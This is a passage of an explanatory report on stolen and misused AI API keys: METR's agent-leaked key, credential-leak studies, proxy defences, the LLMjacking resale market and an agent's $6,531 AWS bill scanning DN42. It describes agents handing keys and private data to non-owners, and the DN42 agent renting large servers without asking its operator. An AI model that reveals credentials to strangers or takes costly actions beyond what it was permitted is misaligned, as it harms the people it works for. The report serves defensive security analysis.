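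AWS widened some existing keys in a similar way when it removed the Bedrock switch that might have protected the three-person agency.

Coding agents can also widen what a key can do. Abbi Labs describes how this can happen when a developer asks an agent to add an AI feature to an app. The agent finds the public Firebase key already in the code, uses it for Gemini and adds Gemini to the list of services the key allows. The public key can then be used to pay for Gemini. Google's June change would not stop this, because the key is now restricted and Gemini is on its list.

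Providers can prevent most of these surprises by limiting every key to a fixed list of services from the start, so that a new service works only if someone adds it to the key. Google now requires at least one such restriction on keys created in its main Cloud Console. Developers have to do a little more work whenever they adopt a new service, but that seems minor compared with the bills in these cases.

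Even when a key is restricted to a fixed list of APIs, the potential cost of losing it can rise. A key restricted to Gemini can use new Gemini models as Google releases them, and some may cost far more to run than any model that existed when the owner created the key.

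## The METR theft: an agent that gave away its key

In March 2026, an attacker stole a METR API key from a researcher's own server by asking an AI agent there to reveal it. The keys that Google's customers lost, by contrast, were in web pages where anyone could read them. METR (2026) published an account of the theft at the end of August, after an investigation with its security consultants.

### How the attacker got in

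The researcher was running agents on a computer rented from AWS under a personal account, and had deliberately made it reachable from the public internet behind a Google login. The app for managing the agents was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code from the researcher's description. A fault in the app silently switched off the login, and for several days anyone who found the address could use the app. The computer held an API key for METR's account for publicly available models.

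METR suspects that the attacker found the app by looking through newly registered websites. A site needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and public logs list new certificates, so people can find a site's name even if nobody links to it. An attacker can search these logs for names that suggest AI agents and then visit each site. The search is worthwhile because attackers can resell stolen model access.

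After getting the key from the agent, the attacker added an SSH key, a credential for remote login, to the server so they could return. METR does not name the model behind the agent or quote the request, so it is unclear whether the agent objected at first.

Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* treats the figure as the credits' commercial value, not METR's loss. Nobody has linked the theft to a known group, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026), and METR has not named the developer.

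### Failing open and failing closed

Suppose an app has to ask Google whether a visitor may enter, but a setting is missing or Google doesn't answer. The app fails closed if it refuses everyone until somebody fixes the problem, and fails open if it lets everyone in. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines failing open as falling back to a state that is less secure than other available options.

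Failing open is hard to notice because the app still works for its owner. If METR's app had failed closed, the researcher could not have logged in and would have looked for the cause. Because it failed open, the fault would only have shown up if someone had tried to get in without a valid account.

METR has not explained what was wrong with the code. It may not matter much that an AI wrote it, because established software has the same kind of fault. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes one in LiteLLM, the library that attackers also compromised in March. When part of LiteLLM failed to validate a visitor's credential, it granted unrestricted access. Attackers exploited this on decoy servers that Wiz had set up to watch them.

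Owners of AI-written apps face an extra risk because they may be unable to check the code. In *Security post-mortem & suggestion*, a post on Google's developer forum, a physician describes building a medical app with the coding agent Antigravity. The physician had told the agent to flag unsafe practices, and it had agreed in writing. It then put a Gemini key in the public part of the app without warning the physician, and thieves ran up about $6,700 in charges.

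### Why an agent reveals its own key

If an agent can run commands and its key is stored where those commands can read it, the agent can print the key and copy it into a reply. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) says that the agent "can both use and reveal the same bearer credential".

A key can also reach the model without anyone asking for it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* examined 17,022 skills (add-on packages of instructions and code for agents) and found vulnerabilities in 520 of them, or about 3%. Debugging messages accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. Developers print these messages to check that their code works, and agent programs pass the printed text to the model, including any keys it contains.

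Once the model can see the key, it has to judge who may have it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) argues that current agents have no reliable way to do this. An agent's instructions may name its owner, but a stranger's messages also reach the model as text, and a stranger can claim to be the owner. METR relied on the login to keep strangers out. After the login failed, the agent may have had no sign that the person typing was an outsider. A researcher could also have an ordinary reason to ask for the key, so better judgement by the model might not have prevented the theft.

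To see how agents treat strangers, Shapira and 19 other researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six agents that had email accounts and could run commands. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. They carried out most requests from people other than their owners, and one handed over a list of 124 emails. Another refused to give a researcher the Social Security number in an email, but sent the whole email, including the number, when the researcher asked for it.

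The agents resisted some attacks. One rejected more than 14 variations of a message that imitated an administrator's commands, and others refused to forge an email or alter stored messages. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not record every failed attempt, so their cases show what can go wrong but not how often.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make a related mistake. The researchers gave seven models made-up passwords and personal details for fictional services, then directed them to deceptive login pages. When the user asked them to sign in, Claude Sonnet 5 submitted information to these pages in 19.9% of cases, the lowest rate, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B did so in 76.7%, the highest.

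These rates cover mistakes of very different severity. Claude Opus 4.8 gave away information in 31.2% of cases, but more than a third of those disclosures went to the correct web address over an unencrypted connection. Someone might intercept the password on the way, but that is much less serious than sending it straight to a thief.

The models leaked less when the user asked them only to sort an inbox, partly because they took fewer actions overall. Opus 4.8's leak rate fell to 1.8%, but the model also failed to complete 88.3% of the genuine login requests. Clearer instructions were more useful. When the user asked GPT-5-mini to sign in, supplying the official address and telling the model to check for a match cut its leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4%, which is still far too high for an agent with an expensive key.

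### Keeping the key out of reach

A safer system never gives the agent the key. Anthropic suggests using a proxy, a program that passes requests from the agent to the provider. The agent sends its request with no key or with a placeholder. The proxy, which runs outside the agent's environment, adds the real key, forwards the request and returns the reply.

Docker's software runs programs in isolated environments called sandboxes and includes a proxy that works this way. In a Collabnix workshop exercise, users ask an agent in one of these sandboxes to print its API key, and it has no key to print. Collabnix also warns that users can still put a key for an unsupported service inside the sandbox, where the agent can read it.

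The proxy has to check where each request is going. Otherwise, an attacker could tell the agent to contact the attacker's own server, and the proxy would attach the key. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a proxy for healthcare agents that refuses requests to unapproved destinations and limits the rate of requests.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, researchers at Corvic tested their company's proxy. They searched the agent's environment and files for the key, and sent requests to websites that repeat back whatever they receive. The proxy passed all 16 checks, though that is a small number and the company was testing its own product. One connection didn't work because the proxy put the key in the wrong part of the request. The service refused the request, and the key did not leak.

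A proxy holding the key could have stopped METR's agent from revealing it, but the attacker could still have told the agent to use the model. The attacker had remote access to the server and might have taken the key from a proxy running there. If the proxy had run on a separate machine, the attacker could have spent METR's credits only through the researcher's server, no faster than the proxy allowed, and only until METR shut the server down. A copied key works from anywhere, and the attacker used this one for three weeks, although the app was exposed for only several days.

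A proxy that holds many keys is also a tempting target. Wiz saw attackers search the memory of running LiteLLM proxies for the master key. A company that puts all its keys behind one proxy therefore has to protect the proxy better than it protected the individual keys.

### Why nobody noticed

METR's thief spent $600,000 over 21 days, or about $28,600 a day and $1,190 an hour. The thieves who took the Mexican firm's Gemini key spent faster, at about $1,715 an hour, but only for two days. A monthly cap of $200,000, like the one on Anthropic's Scale tier, would have stopped METR's thief after about a week.

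METR runs large evaluations, so its staff were used to heavy traffic. They had also come to expect strange errors, including false reports that METR had reached a rate limit, because its tests of unreleased models produced so many of them.

Real rate-limit errors could have been a clue to the theft, because a thief who uses up an account's allowance causes the owner's requests to fail too. But some users of METR's usage dashboard could not see which requests the provider had refused for this reason, so a researcher who suspected a real problem might have been unable to check.

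The free credits removed another safeguard, because METR had no budget to exceed and did not receive the bill that a paying customer would have. At the time, it also could not set a spending limit on this kind of key.

### METR's response

METR eventually realised that the increase in use was not part of an evaluation and traced it to the researcher's server. It stopped the server, replaced all the credentials on it, revoked the researcher's access and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also kept copies of both machines' contents for the investigation. METR and its consultant, Calif, found no sign that the attacker had compromised anything beyond the one key.

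METR then tightened its rules on keeping credentials on personal machines and began reviewing the security of apps that researchers make public. It worked to remove meaningless alerts and added spending alerts to its keys where it could. By the end of July, it had also hired a security lead, begun monitoring its keys for unusual use, and shortened the life of its credentials. METR's published measures do not include keeping keys out of agents' reach.

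The attacker could use the stolen key only for models that were already available to the public. The theft could have been much more serious, because METR also has keys for unreleased models and for models without the usual safeguards, as well as confidential information about AI companies' systems. It keeps these separate from its ordinary research, and the researcher had no access to them.

That separation was imperfect. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, a bug in a METR website could have exposed unpublished evaluation data, including some sensitive material that METR had put in the database by mistake. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no evidence that the attackers had discovered it.

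### What an alert could have caught

Almost any alert would have caught the theft from the Mexican firm, because the firm's normal use was so small. Whether an alert would have caught the theft at METR depends on how much METR's daily use normally varied, and METR has not published those figures.

Suppose METR's normal daily use had a standard deviation of $30,000, meaning that a typical day was roughly that far above or below the average. An alert set at three standard deviations would go off at $90,000 above the average. The theft added only $28,600 a day, so the alert would have missed it on most days. Adding up the use over several days makes a theft easier to see, because normal highs and lows partly cancel out while the theft keeps growing:

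theft ÷ normal variation = 28,600n ÷ (30,000√n) ≈ 0.95√n

Here n is the number of days. The theft reaches three standard deviations after about ten days, by which time the thief has used $286,000. The calculation assumes that one day's use doesn't affect the next. Evaluations often last longer than a day, so a real alert would need more time or produce more false alarms.

METR could have done better by monitoring API use in smaller units than the whole organisation. One researcher's server probably needed far less, so if it had had its own key, an extra $28,600 a day would have been obvious. METR could also have compared each day's use with a list of the evaluations it was running and investigated any use the list didn't explain. This comparison works even if use is very irregular, provided that staff keep the list up to date.

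Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy credential, so any attempt to use one can raise an alarm without a record of normal use for comparison. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes placing fake AWS credentials on servers built to attract attackers. Over six days, one operator stole 53 of them and tried to run a cheap model with each within ten seconds of taking it. A decoy next to METR's real key might have exposed the attacker on the first day, but only if the attacker had tried it.

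Sometimes the provider notices a theft first. Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing*, reports that in October an AI provider alerted Comet, which makes software for testing AI applications, to unusual activity. An intruder had obtained 29 keys. Customers can also notice a theft if their normal use is steady enough. After a breach at Braintrust, a company that stores its customers' AI keys, three customers reported suspicious spikes in usage, according to SecurityWeek. In METR's case, the developer seems to have learned of the theft from METR. The developer could see the traffic throughout, but an evaluator's normal use may look as odd to a provider as a thief's.

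## The resale of stolen model access

Many people who steal model keys resell the access instead of using it themselves. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on Mandiant's work with victims, describes an underground market for this access.

### From theft to storefront

Thieves collect keys, test them and pool them behind a proxy. A storefront then sells subscriptions to the pool. According to Muncaster, Google has begun to see a division of labour between people who break into accounts and people who make money from the access.

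Besides searching public code, thieves collect credentials with infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from a victim's computer. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by the login and identity software company Okta, examines data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. A seller had given the data away on the messaging service Telegram to attract paying subscribers. Okta found 24 working API keys for AI services in it, about one for every 245 computers.

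Session tokens, the credentials that keep a browser logged in, were more common. The data included 164 unexpired ones for Anthropic accounts. Okta concludes that most of the infected computers held AI-related session tokens, but it counts Google logins, which were on 4,144 of the computers and which people also use for email and other Google services.

An attacker can get many keys at once by breaking into a platform that stores them for its customers. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), an article for Wiz, counts at least nine such platforms that disclosed security incidents in October 2026. The attackers looked for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models. One of the platforms, Zeabur, is closing down because of its breach.

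Wiz followed two business customers' keys after one of these breaches. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested each key with a single request, as part of a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. For the next few days, each key received between 14 and 120 small requests a day, which Wiz interprets as an automatic check that it still worked. Four days after the first test, the thieves began using one key heavily. They made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours before the owner or provider dealt with the key, and about 90% of the calls succeeded.

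The owner therefore had four days to cancel the key before the expensive use began. A few dozen extra requests would have been hard to spot, because the platform was already using the key heavily. But the first test came from a home internet address, and a rule that accepted requests only from the platform's own addresses would have blocked it.

A reseller's proxy works much like those companies use to protect their own keys. The buyer gets a new key that works only with that proxy, which adds one of the stolen keys to each request and records the buyer's usage. If an owner cancels a stolen key, the proxy can switch to another. Google calls these services "LLM Mixers", and Unit 42 calls them "transfer stations".

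Jet Night, one of the services Google names, advertised unlimited use for about $60 a month. Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, reports that a legitimate equivalent typically costs $100 to $250, and that Google believes Jet Night needs stolen keys to make a profit. The 50,000-token request to Claude Fable 5.2 described earlier costs 48 cents, so $60 pays for 125 such requests. An agent that made one a minute would use them up in just over two hours. A reseller paying list prices would lose money on almost anyone who ran an agent regularly, which supports Google's view.

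*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes several Mandiant cases in which organisations were billed for AI services they had never activated. The thieves had stolen cloud credentials with enough permissions to turn the services on. Unit 42 warns that a thief with a privileged developer's account can also remove billing limits and disable alerts, so a spending cap protects the owner only if the thief cannot use the stolen credential to raise it. One attacker in Google's report monitored the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing, so may have known the size of the bill before the victim did.

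### Who buys, and why

Many buyers are looking for low prices. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, an article for Okta, Kirk (2026) found discounts of as much as 70% to 90% on standard subscriptions. Unit 42 says many customers of transfer stations are developers looking for cheap access. Some may not know they are buying anything illicit, because the sellers' websites can look professional.

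Other buyers cannot get an account of their own. American companies do not offer their leading models in China, and China blocks or bans some of them. According to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, Chinese-language sellers appear to outnumber English-language ones and to operate on a much larger scale. Many advertise on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) also found thieves selling to people banned by a provider and to customers in sanctioned countries.

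Resellers also offer some anonymity, which is useful to someone who wants a model's help with a crime. A buyer can pay in cryptocurrency, often without giving a name, and the provider sees the proxy's address instead of the buyer's. A provider that detects the misuse may close the victim's account, but the buyer can continue through another key in the pool. Kirk points out that investigators also have more trouble tracing the crime to the person responsible.

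Some buyers may want a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model, a practice called distillation. OpenCode and CommandCode, two platforms on Wiz's list, blamed their October breaches on distillation attempts. That would help explain why thieves need so many keys, since a company training a model can use far more text than an ordinary developer. But the explanation comes from the victims, and the thefts don't confirm it, because an intruder who wanted to resell the access would steal the same keys.

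Buyers take risks too. The reseller can read everything that passes through its proxy, including a company's private code, and may sell that data. It may also charge for an expensive model and secretly supply a cheaper one. Unit 42 warns that resellers can search customers' requests for sensitive information and use it to attack them later, so someone who buys stolen access for a coding agent may lose their own credentials.

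### Cheap access without stolen keys

A very low price does not prove that a seller uses stolen keys. Okta investigated a service called Poison Claude, which said it relied on accounts with free introductory credit. AWS was offering new customers $100 in credit that they could spend on Bedrock, and another $100 for completing certain tasks. Poison Claude bought these accounts, pooled them and charged its customers 5% to 15% of the official price per token.

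At those rates, the service would take in only $5 to $15 from an account with $100 of credit, so it had to buy the accounts for less than that to make a profit. An error by its operators revealed it had 881 users. Another reseller, Ecomagent, said it used credits meant for start-ups, which can be worth much more. Google offers some AI start-ups up to $350,000 in credits.

The company that gave away the credit bears the loss in these schemes, and no customer receives a surprise bill. Resellers can also mix free accounts with stolen keys, so the size of the discount market doesn't reliably show how much theft there is.

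Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated attempts to open accounts at one AI video company, but its sources disagree about the period. Kirk gives it as one month, or roughly 3,500 attempts a day. Okta's fuller write-up gives it as 1 June 2023 to 1 July 2026, just over three years, or fewer than 100 a day. The "2023" may be a misprint for 2026, which would make the two periods match.

### From Sysdig's warning to a market

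Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024, after finding attackers using stolen cloud credentials to try to run Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 3 models. The attackers used a proxy, which suggested that they planned to sell the access. Sysdig estimated that such a theft could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day if unnoticed. This was a worst case for the models of the time, and no victim had received such a bill.

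By September 2024, Sysdig had raised its estimate to more than $100,000 a day because newer models cost more. It had also seen attackers try to enable models that the account's owner had not. Two years later, Mandiant's cases included actual charges on that scale.

Attackers quickly began targeting new models. Morin reports that they went after DeepSeek-V3 within days of its release. She argues that the growth of a resale market matters because people without technical skills can now buy access they could not have stolen.

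*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes one such market. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. They linked attacks on exposed AI servers to silver.inc, a website that resold access to more than 30 model providers and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. Many of the servers belonged to organisations that hosted their own models and had left the servers open to the internet without a login. Attackers could use these servers without stealing a key, and the owners paid for the computing power.

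Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions on a decoy server over 40 days, so the total does not measure victims or losses. It also includes a separate campaign against MCP servers, which produced 60% of the traffic by late January. Pillar gives an average of 972 attacks a day, but 35,000 sessions over 40 days is 875 a day.

The decoy is better evidence of how quickly resellers act than of the scale of their activity. Attempts from silver.inc's systems typically came two to eight hours after public scanning services had examined the decoy, so someone who briefly exposes a model server for a test may attract a reseller the same day.

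### The cost per call

Google reports that attackers in one case made more than 500,000 calls to a model in under eight hours. It also reports that Jet Night passed almost $1 million in costs to a victim. If both figures describe the same eight hours, then:

cost per call ≈ $1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = $2

cost per hour ≈ $1,000,000 ÷ 8 = $125,000

That hourly rate is about 100 times the average in the METR theft. It is also more than 30 times what a customer on Anthropic's Scale tier could spend on Fable 5.2 within the standard rate limits. The thieves would have needed an account with much higher limits, or to use several accounts or models at once.

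An average of $2 a call is possible but high for half a million calls, especially if some of the input came from the cache. At Fable 5.2's prices, $2 buys 200,000 tokens of input and 10,000 tokens of output, which a coding agent working on a large program can use in one call.

The loss of almost $1 million may have built up over more than eight hours. Sugue reports the calls and the money in separate sentences. Duggan attributes both to Jet Night, but does not say that the whole sum came from those eight hours. Google's headline figure for one day is "exceeding $100,000". Google would probably have given a larger figure if almost $1 million had been lost in a single working day. At 48 cents a call, 500,000 calls would cost $240,000, or $30,000 an hour. That is closer to Google's daily figure, though the real price of the calls is unknown.

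Unit 42's figures imply a much lower cost of roughly one cent per call. It says that transfer stations can generate tens of millions of calls a day and hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees. The number of calls is a poor guide to the bill, since the roughly 720,000 successful calls in Wiz's case would have cost about $7,200 at one cent each and $1.44 million at $2 each. The lower figure is unlikely because the thieves mostly used Anthropic's expensive Opus models, but the bill also depends on how much text each call contained.

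### Counting the million-dollar victims

Unit 42, Okta and Google have each described an unnamed victim that lost almost $1 million, and it may be the same victim. Unit 42 reports nearly $1 million in charges "before discovery and containment". Kirk, writing for Okta, says one organisation's bill came to nearly $1 million before the fraud "was discovered and contained". The wording is so similar that Okta may have taken the case from Unit 42.

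The cases could also be separate. Google says that total charges reached $1 million at "some organizations", which suggests that more than one victim was charged about that much. Until the companies give dates or name the providers involved, the reports establish at least one loss of this size, and adding their figures together could count the same loss three times.

| Reporter | Figure | What it measures |
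|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, May 2024 | More than $46,000 a day | Estimate of a worst case |
| Sysdig, September 2024 | More than $100,000 a day | Estimate with newer models |
| Pillar Security, January 2026 | 35,000 attack sessions | Activity on a decoy, with no victims |
| Okta, September 2026 | $25,000 | One software architect's bill |
| Okta, September 2026 | Nearly $1 million | One organisation's bill, possibly Unit 42's case |
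| Unit 42, undated | Nearly $1 million | Charges in its own casework |
| Wiz, October 2026 | About 800,000 calls in 30 hours | Recorded use of one stolen key |
| Google, November 2026 | More than $100,000 in a day | Charges in Mandiant's casework |
| Google, November 2026 | Almost $1 million | Charges passed to one victim by Jet Night |

All of these companies sell security products or services, so they have good reason to publicise their most dramatic cases. Google, unusually, also gets paid when thieves run Gemini on a customer's account. The charges in Mandiant's and Unit 42's casework are still better evidence than Sysdig's estimates, because victims actually incurred them, but they can't show what a typical theft costs. Google selected the cases it published and, as Duggan notes, gives neither the number of victims nor the total loss.

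Smaller losses may be much more common. After the OpenCode breach, people on social media reported bills of hundreds to thousands of dollars, according to Read and McCarthy. Companies like Mandiant rarely investigate losses of this size, and no one counts the bills that victims pay without complaint.

Unit 42 says that victims have very little chance of recovering the money. Google did approve a refund for the owner of the 2018 Maps key, but that customer waited for months and could point to a flaw in Google's own system. Someone who lost a key to an infostealer would have a weaker case.

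### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The best-known legal action against this trade is Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* cites the group's abuse of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as a high-profile example of LLMjacking. Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, at first against ten people it could not name. It accused them of using customers' stolen keys to reach OpenAI's image-making models on Azure and of selling that access with tools for bypassing the models' safeguards. According to Microsoft, buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

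Those buyers wanted to avoid the safeguards, which an ordinary subscription would not have let them do at any price. A cheaper legitimate service might win back developers who use resellers to save money, but it would not attract these buyers.

The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. The seizure disrupted the service before any ruling on whether the defendants were liable. Microsoft said some members of the group then began to blame one another. In February 2025, it named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer people to the police in the United States and elsewhere.

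The case also casts doubt on Pillar's claim that silver.inc was the first resale operation of this kind to be publicly traced to a named operator. Pillar identified its main suspect by an online alias in January 2026, almost a year after Microsoft named the four defendants.

Seizing a website does not cancel the stolen keys behind it, and a reseller can open another site. When Pillar published its findings, it reported that silver.inc was still operating. Okta reported Poison Claude to Cloudflare, which helps websites handle traffic and hide the location of their servers. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site, but by 16 July 2026 it had declined to act against a second address that Poison Claude used.

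Model providers can make it harder for resellers to obtain accounts. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would require some new customers to show a government identity document and take a live selfie, which makes fake accounts more expensive to create in bulk. These checks may also make stolen accounts more valuable, because the real owner has already passed them. Okta reports that some providers now respond to signs of a hijacked account by logging the user out and removing the payment card, which can limit the victim's loss even if nobody identifies the reseller.

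## An agent with full cloud access: the DN42 scan

In May 2026, an AI agent ran up a $6,531.30 AWS bill in about a day while trying to scan DN42, a private network where hobbyists learn how internet providers work. The agent used a key its operator had given it, not a stolen one. DN42 members link their machines over encrypted connections and practise with the routing and naming systems that the real internet uses. Lan Tian, a network engineer and DN42 member, reconstructs the case from chat logs and public messages in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026).

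### What the agent did

On 9 May, the agent asked DN42's volunteers to register it so that it could "create an index of the network". It said its AWS key would expire the following week, which its operator had set as the deadline. It also said its instructions did not let it write code in repositories, so it wanted a person to handle the registration. The volunteers told it to read the guide and ask its operator for permission. The operator agreed, and the agent submitted a request to join.

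The request described a plan to scan the network every hour at a combined 100 gigabits per second. The agent had chosen five of AWS's m8g.12xlarge servers, which AWS rates at 48 virtual processors and 22.5 gigabits per second each. It added load balancers, which spread traffic between servers, and Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. The agent rented all this before DN42 had given it access. It then reminded the volunteers that the servers were "standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour", according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance.

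The agent had asked for permission to write to a repository, which costs nothing, but apparently rented the servers without asking. Its operator had restricted its use of repositories but given it full access to AWS.

The operator shut the agent down after about a day, complaining of "much charges on card". The volunteers still had not accepted the request to join, so the servers had probably never scanned DN42. The DN42 mailing list then received a request for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum to cover the bill, which members refused. The operator later said that AWS had reduced the charge to $1,894.

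Outsiders can't check most of this. Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, notes that the original messages are behind a login or missing from the public archive. Lan Tian gives the bill as $6,531.30 in one place and $6,531.10 in another. Both the bill and the reduction are the operator's own figures. One DN42 member suspected a scam from the start, and the request for donations fits that suspicion, but a scammer would have had little reason to announce later that the bill had fallen by 71%. "Bankrupted" is probably an exaggeration, since the operator was already planning to start another agent.

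### A job for a $5 server

DN42's members do not generally object to scans. Lan Tian explains that people who run one usually announce it first, let others opt out and keep the request rate reasonable. This agent described its plan as "unobtrusive", but it proposed to send 100 gigabits per second into a network whose members had connections of 0.1 to 1 gigabit per second.

The plan was also impossible. The agent wanted to scan a range of private internet addresses called fd00::/8, which contains 2¹²⁰ addresses. A single local network within that range normally has 2⁶⁴. Suppose that a ping, the short message that tests whether a machine answers, takes up 64 bytes. A 100-gigabit connection can then send about 195 million pings a second:

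2⁶⁴ addresses ÷ 195 million per second ≈ 9.4 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 3,000 years

One DN42 member made a similar estimate during the discussion, on the order of a thousand years. The full range contains about 72 quadrillion blocks of that size, so renting more servers would not have helped.

Almost all of these addresses are unused. DN42's registry lists the ranges that members have claimed, and a sensible scan would check only those. InfoQ reports that the community estimated a server costing $5 a month would have been enough, presumably for a scan like this, and the agent's bill would have paid for that server for 109 years.

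*An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* argues that agents choose the most expensive defensible reading of a goal "every time", because training rewards it. One incident can't support such a general claim, but it shows that an agent can produce a detailed and confident plan without doing the simple division that would have ruled the plan out.

### Paying for the same servers again

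The oversized servers account for only a small part of the bill. Holori's *AWS m8g.48xlarge Price* lists a server four times as large at $8.617 an hour in one AWS region in the US. If price is proportional to size, the agent's five servers together cost $10.77 an hour, or about $259 a day. The operator blamed the much larger total on repeated deployments, each of which created the servers, load balancers and functions again.

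The problem was that the deployments were not idempotent. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

The instruction "make sure that five servers are running" is idempotent because repeating it adds nothing once five are running, whereas repeating "start five servers" leaves ten.

This matters most when a program gets no reply to a request, because it can't tell whether the request failed or only the reply got lost. It can safely repeat an idempotent request in either case, but repeating "start five servers" may mean paying for ten. Agents have many chances to make this mistake because they work "in a loop", as Brooker puts it in *Agent Safety is a Box* (2026), and on any pass an agent may retry a step, revise its plan or lose track of what it has already done.

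The agent was using CloudFormation, an AWS tool that normally prevents this kind of duplication. CloudFormation creates everything in a template as a named group, called a stack. Applying an unchanged template to the same stack again creates nothing new, but the agent probably created a stack under a new name each time. AWS also lets a program attach a unique label to a request for servers, so that if the same request arrives twice, AWS returns the original servers instead of starting more.

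Without such protection, the cost grows faster than the number of deployments, because the earlier servers keep running:

total cost = c × d × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

Here c is the hourly cost of one set of servers, d is the number of hours between deployments, and n is the number of deployments. Deploying once an hour for 24 hours would cost about $3,230, compared with $259 for a single set. Deploying every half hour would cost about $6,330, close to the actual bill.

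That match may be a coincidence, and only an itemised bill could show whether it is. Half-hourly deployments would have left 240 servers running, but AWS quotas might have stopped an ordinary account well before that. A DN42 member mentioned "30 aws servers" in passing, which would be six sets. Even if all 30 ran for a full day, they would have cost only about $1,550, so most of the bill would have come from load balancers, functions, data transfer or something else.

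### Volunteers who wasted the agent's money

The volunteers also tried to make the agent spend more. Lan Tian describes a "silent consensus" in DN42's chat channel to waste the agent's tokens and the operator's money on AWS. One member asked it to calculate how long its scan would take. Others discussed an opt-out procedure with it, and it ended up building a website that gave members a "Network Color and Happiness Level".

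One volunteer sent the agent to a tarpit, a website that generates endless meaningless text to waste the time of AI programs. This didn't work. The agent reported that the page contained only random words and no useful feedback.

The volunteers were carrying out a small denial-of-wallet attack, although it is unclear how much it cost. Any tokens they made the agent waste would normally appear on the model provider's bill, separate from the $6,531.30 that AWS charged. But keeping the agent busy may also have raised the AWS bill by delaying its shutdown, since the servers cost money every hour.

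The DN42 members had reason to be angry, because the planned scan could have overwhelmed their connections. But the agent needed their approval to join, so they could have protected the network by refusing. Instead, they punished an operator who may not have known what the agent was doing. DN42 later banned the agent and made a rule that only real people can take part.

### Full access and a late discovery

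The operator's only limit on the key was that it would expire the following week. At the bill's average rate of about $272 an hour, a full week would have cost roughly $45,700. Expiry protects well against a thief who wants to use a key for months, but here it may have made matters worse by giving the agent a deadline.

AWS warns that developers often give agents similar access by letting them use the developers' own administrator credentials. Those credentials carry broad permissions because a person is expected to use them with judgement. An agent can use them much faster and without a person's judgement.

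The operator learned of the spending from several credit card charges. As Kelly points out, nobody has established whether the operator had set up any alerts, so the case isn't evidence that AWS's alerts failed. The volunteers knew about the spending much earlier because the agent kept mentioning it, but they didn't want to help.

The three-person agency that lost $14,000 in a day to thieves using Bedrock also found out from its card. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, described the theft on LinkedIn. The agency's keys could run every Bedrock model, though its chatbot needed only Haiku. The DN42 operator made much the same mistake by giving an agent control of a whole AWS account for a job that needed one small server.

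The agency didn't need to keep permanent keys on its server. For more than a decade, AWS has let customers assign a server a role that gives its programs temporary credentials. Permanent keys are still common, though. Paz reports on AWS's security blog that exposed long-term credentials remain the most common way attackers get in, among the break-ins AWS's response team investigates. A role isn't a complete defence, because an attacker who can run commands on the server may be able to request new credentials for as long as they keep that access.

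### Limits that act before the bill

A company can group several AWS accounts into one organisation. A service control policy on one of those accounts limits what anyone using it can do. If the policy forbids large servers, AWS won't start one even for a user with full administrator access. The policy has to be set from outside the agent's account, and it does not restrict the organisation's management account. Someone with a single AWS account, as the DN42 operator may have had, would therefore need to create a second one for the agent.

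Separate accounts also make it practical to set strict limits. A ban on large servers might break a company's main website, but it does no harm in an account used only for a small scanning job. The agency could have put its chatbot in an account that allowed only Haiku.

Schmidt recommends denying expensive server types and sending an alert whenever someone starts one. Requests to start a server, create a stack or run a model appear within minutes in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, but their cost can take a day to reach the billing data.

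| Control | DN42 scan | Bedrock theft |
|---|---|---|
| Deny large server types | Blocks the agent's first order | No effect, because the charges were for models |
| Allow only Haiku | No effect on the server bill | Blocks the dearer models |
| Set a low quota for servers | Stops the duplication | No effect |
| Replace permanent keys with a role | No effect while the agent is running | Makes a copied credential expire |
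| Alert on actions | Warns within minutes of the first order | Warns within minutes if the alert ignores normal use |

An agent restricted to the smallest server in the same family, with one virtual processor, could still have duplicated servers, starting five more every half hour. They would have cost about $132 over the day instead of $6,330. That loss is tolerable, but a quota on the number of servers would have kept it to a few dollars.

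InfoQ's article claims that controls like these would have reduced both incidents to "blocked API calls". That is true of the DN42 agent's order for large servers, but thieves with the agency's key could still have run Haiku. The agency's loss would have depended on Haiku's price and any rate limit.

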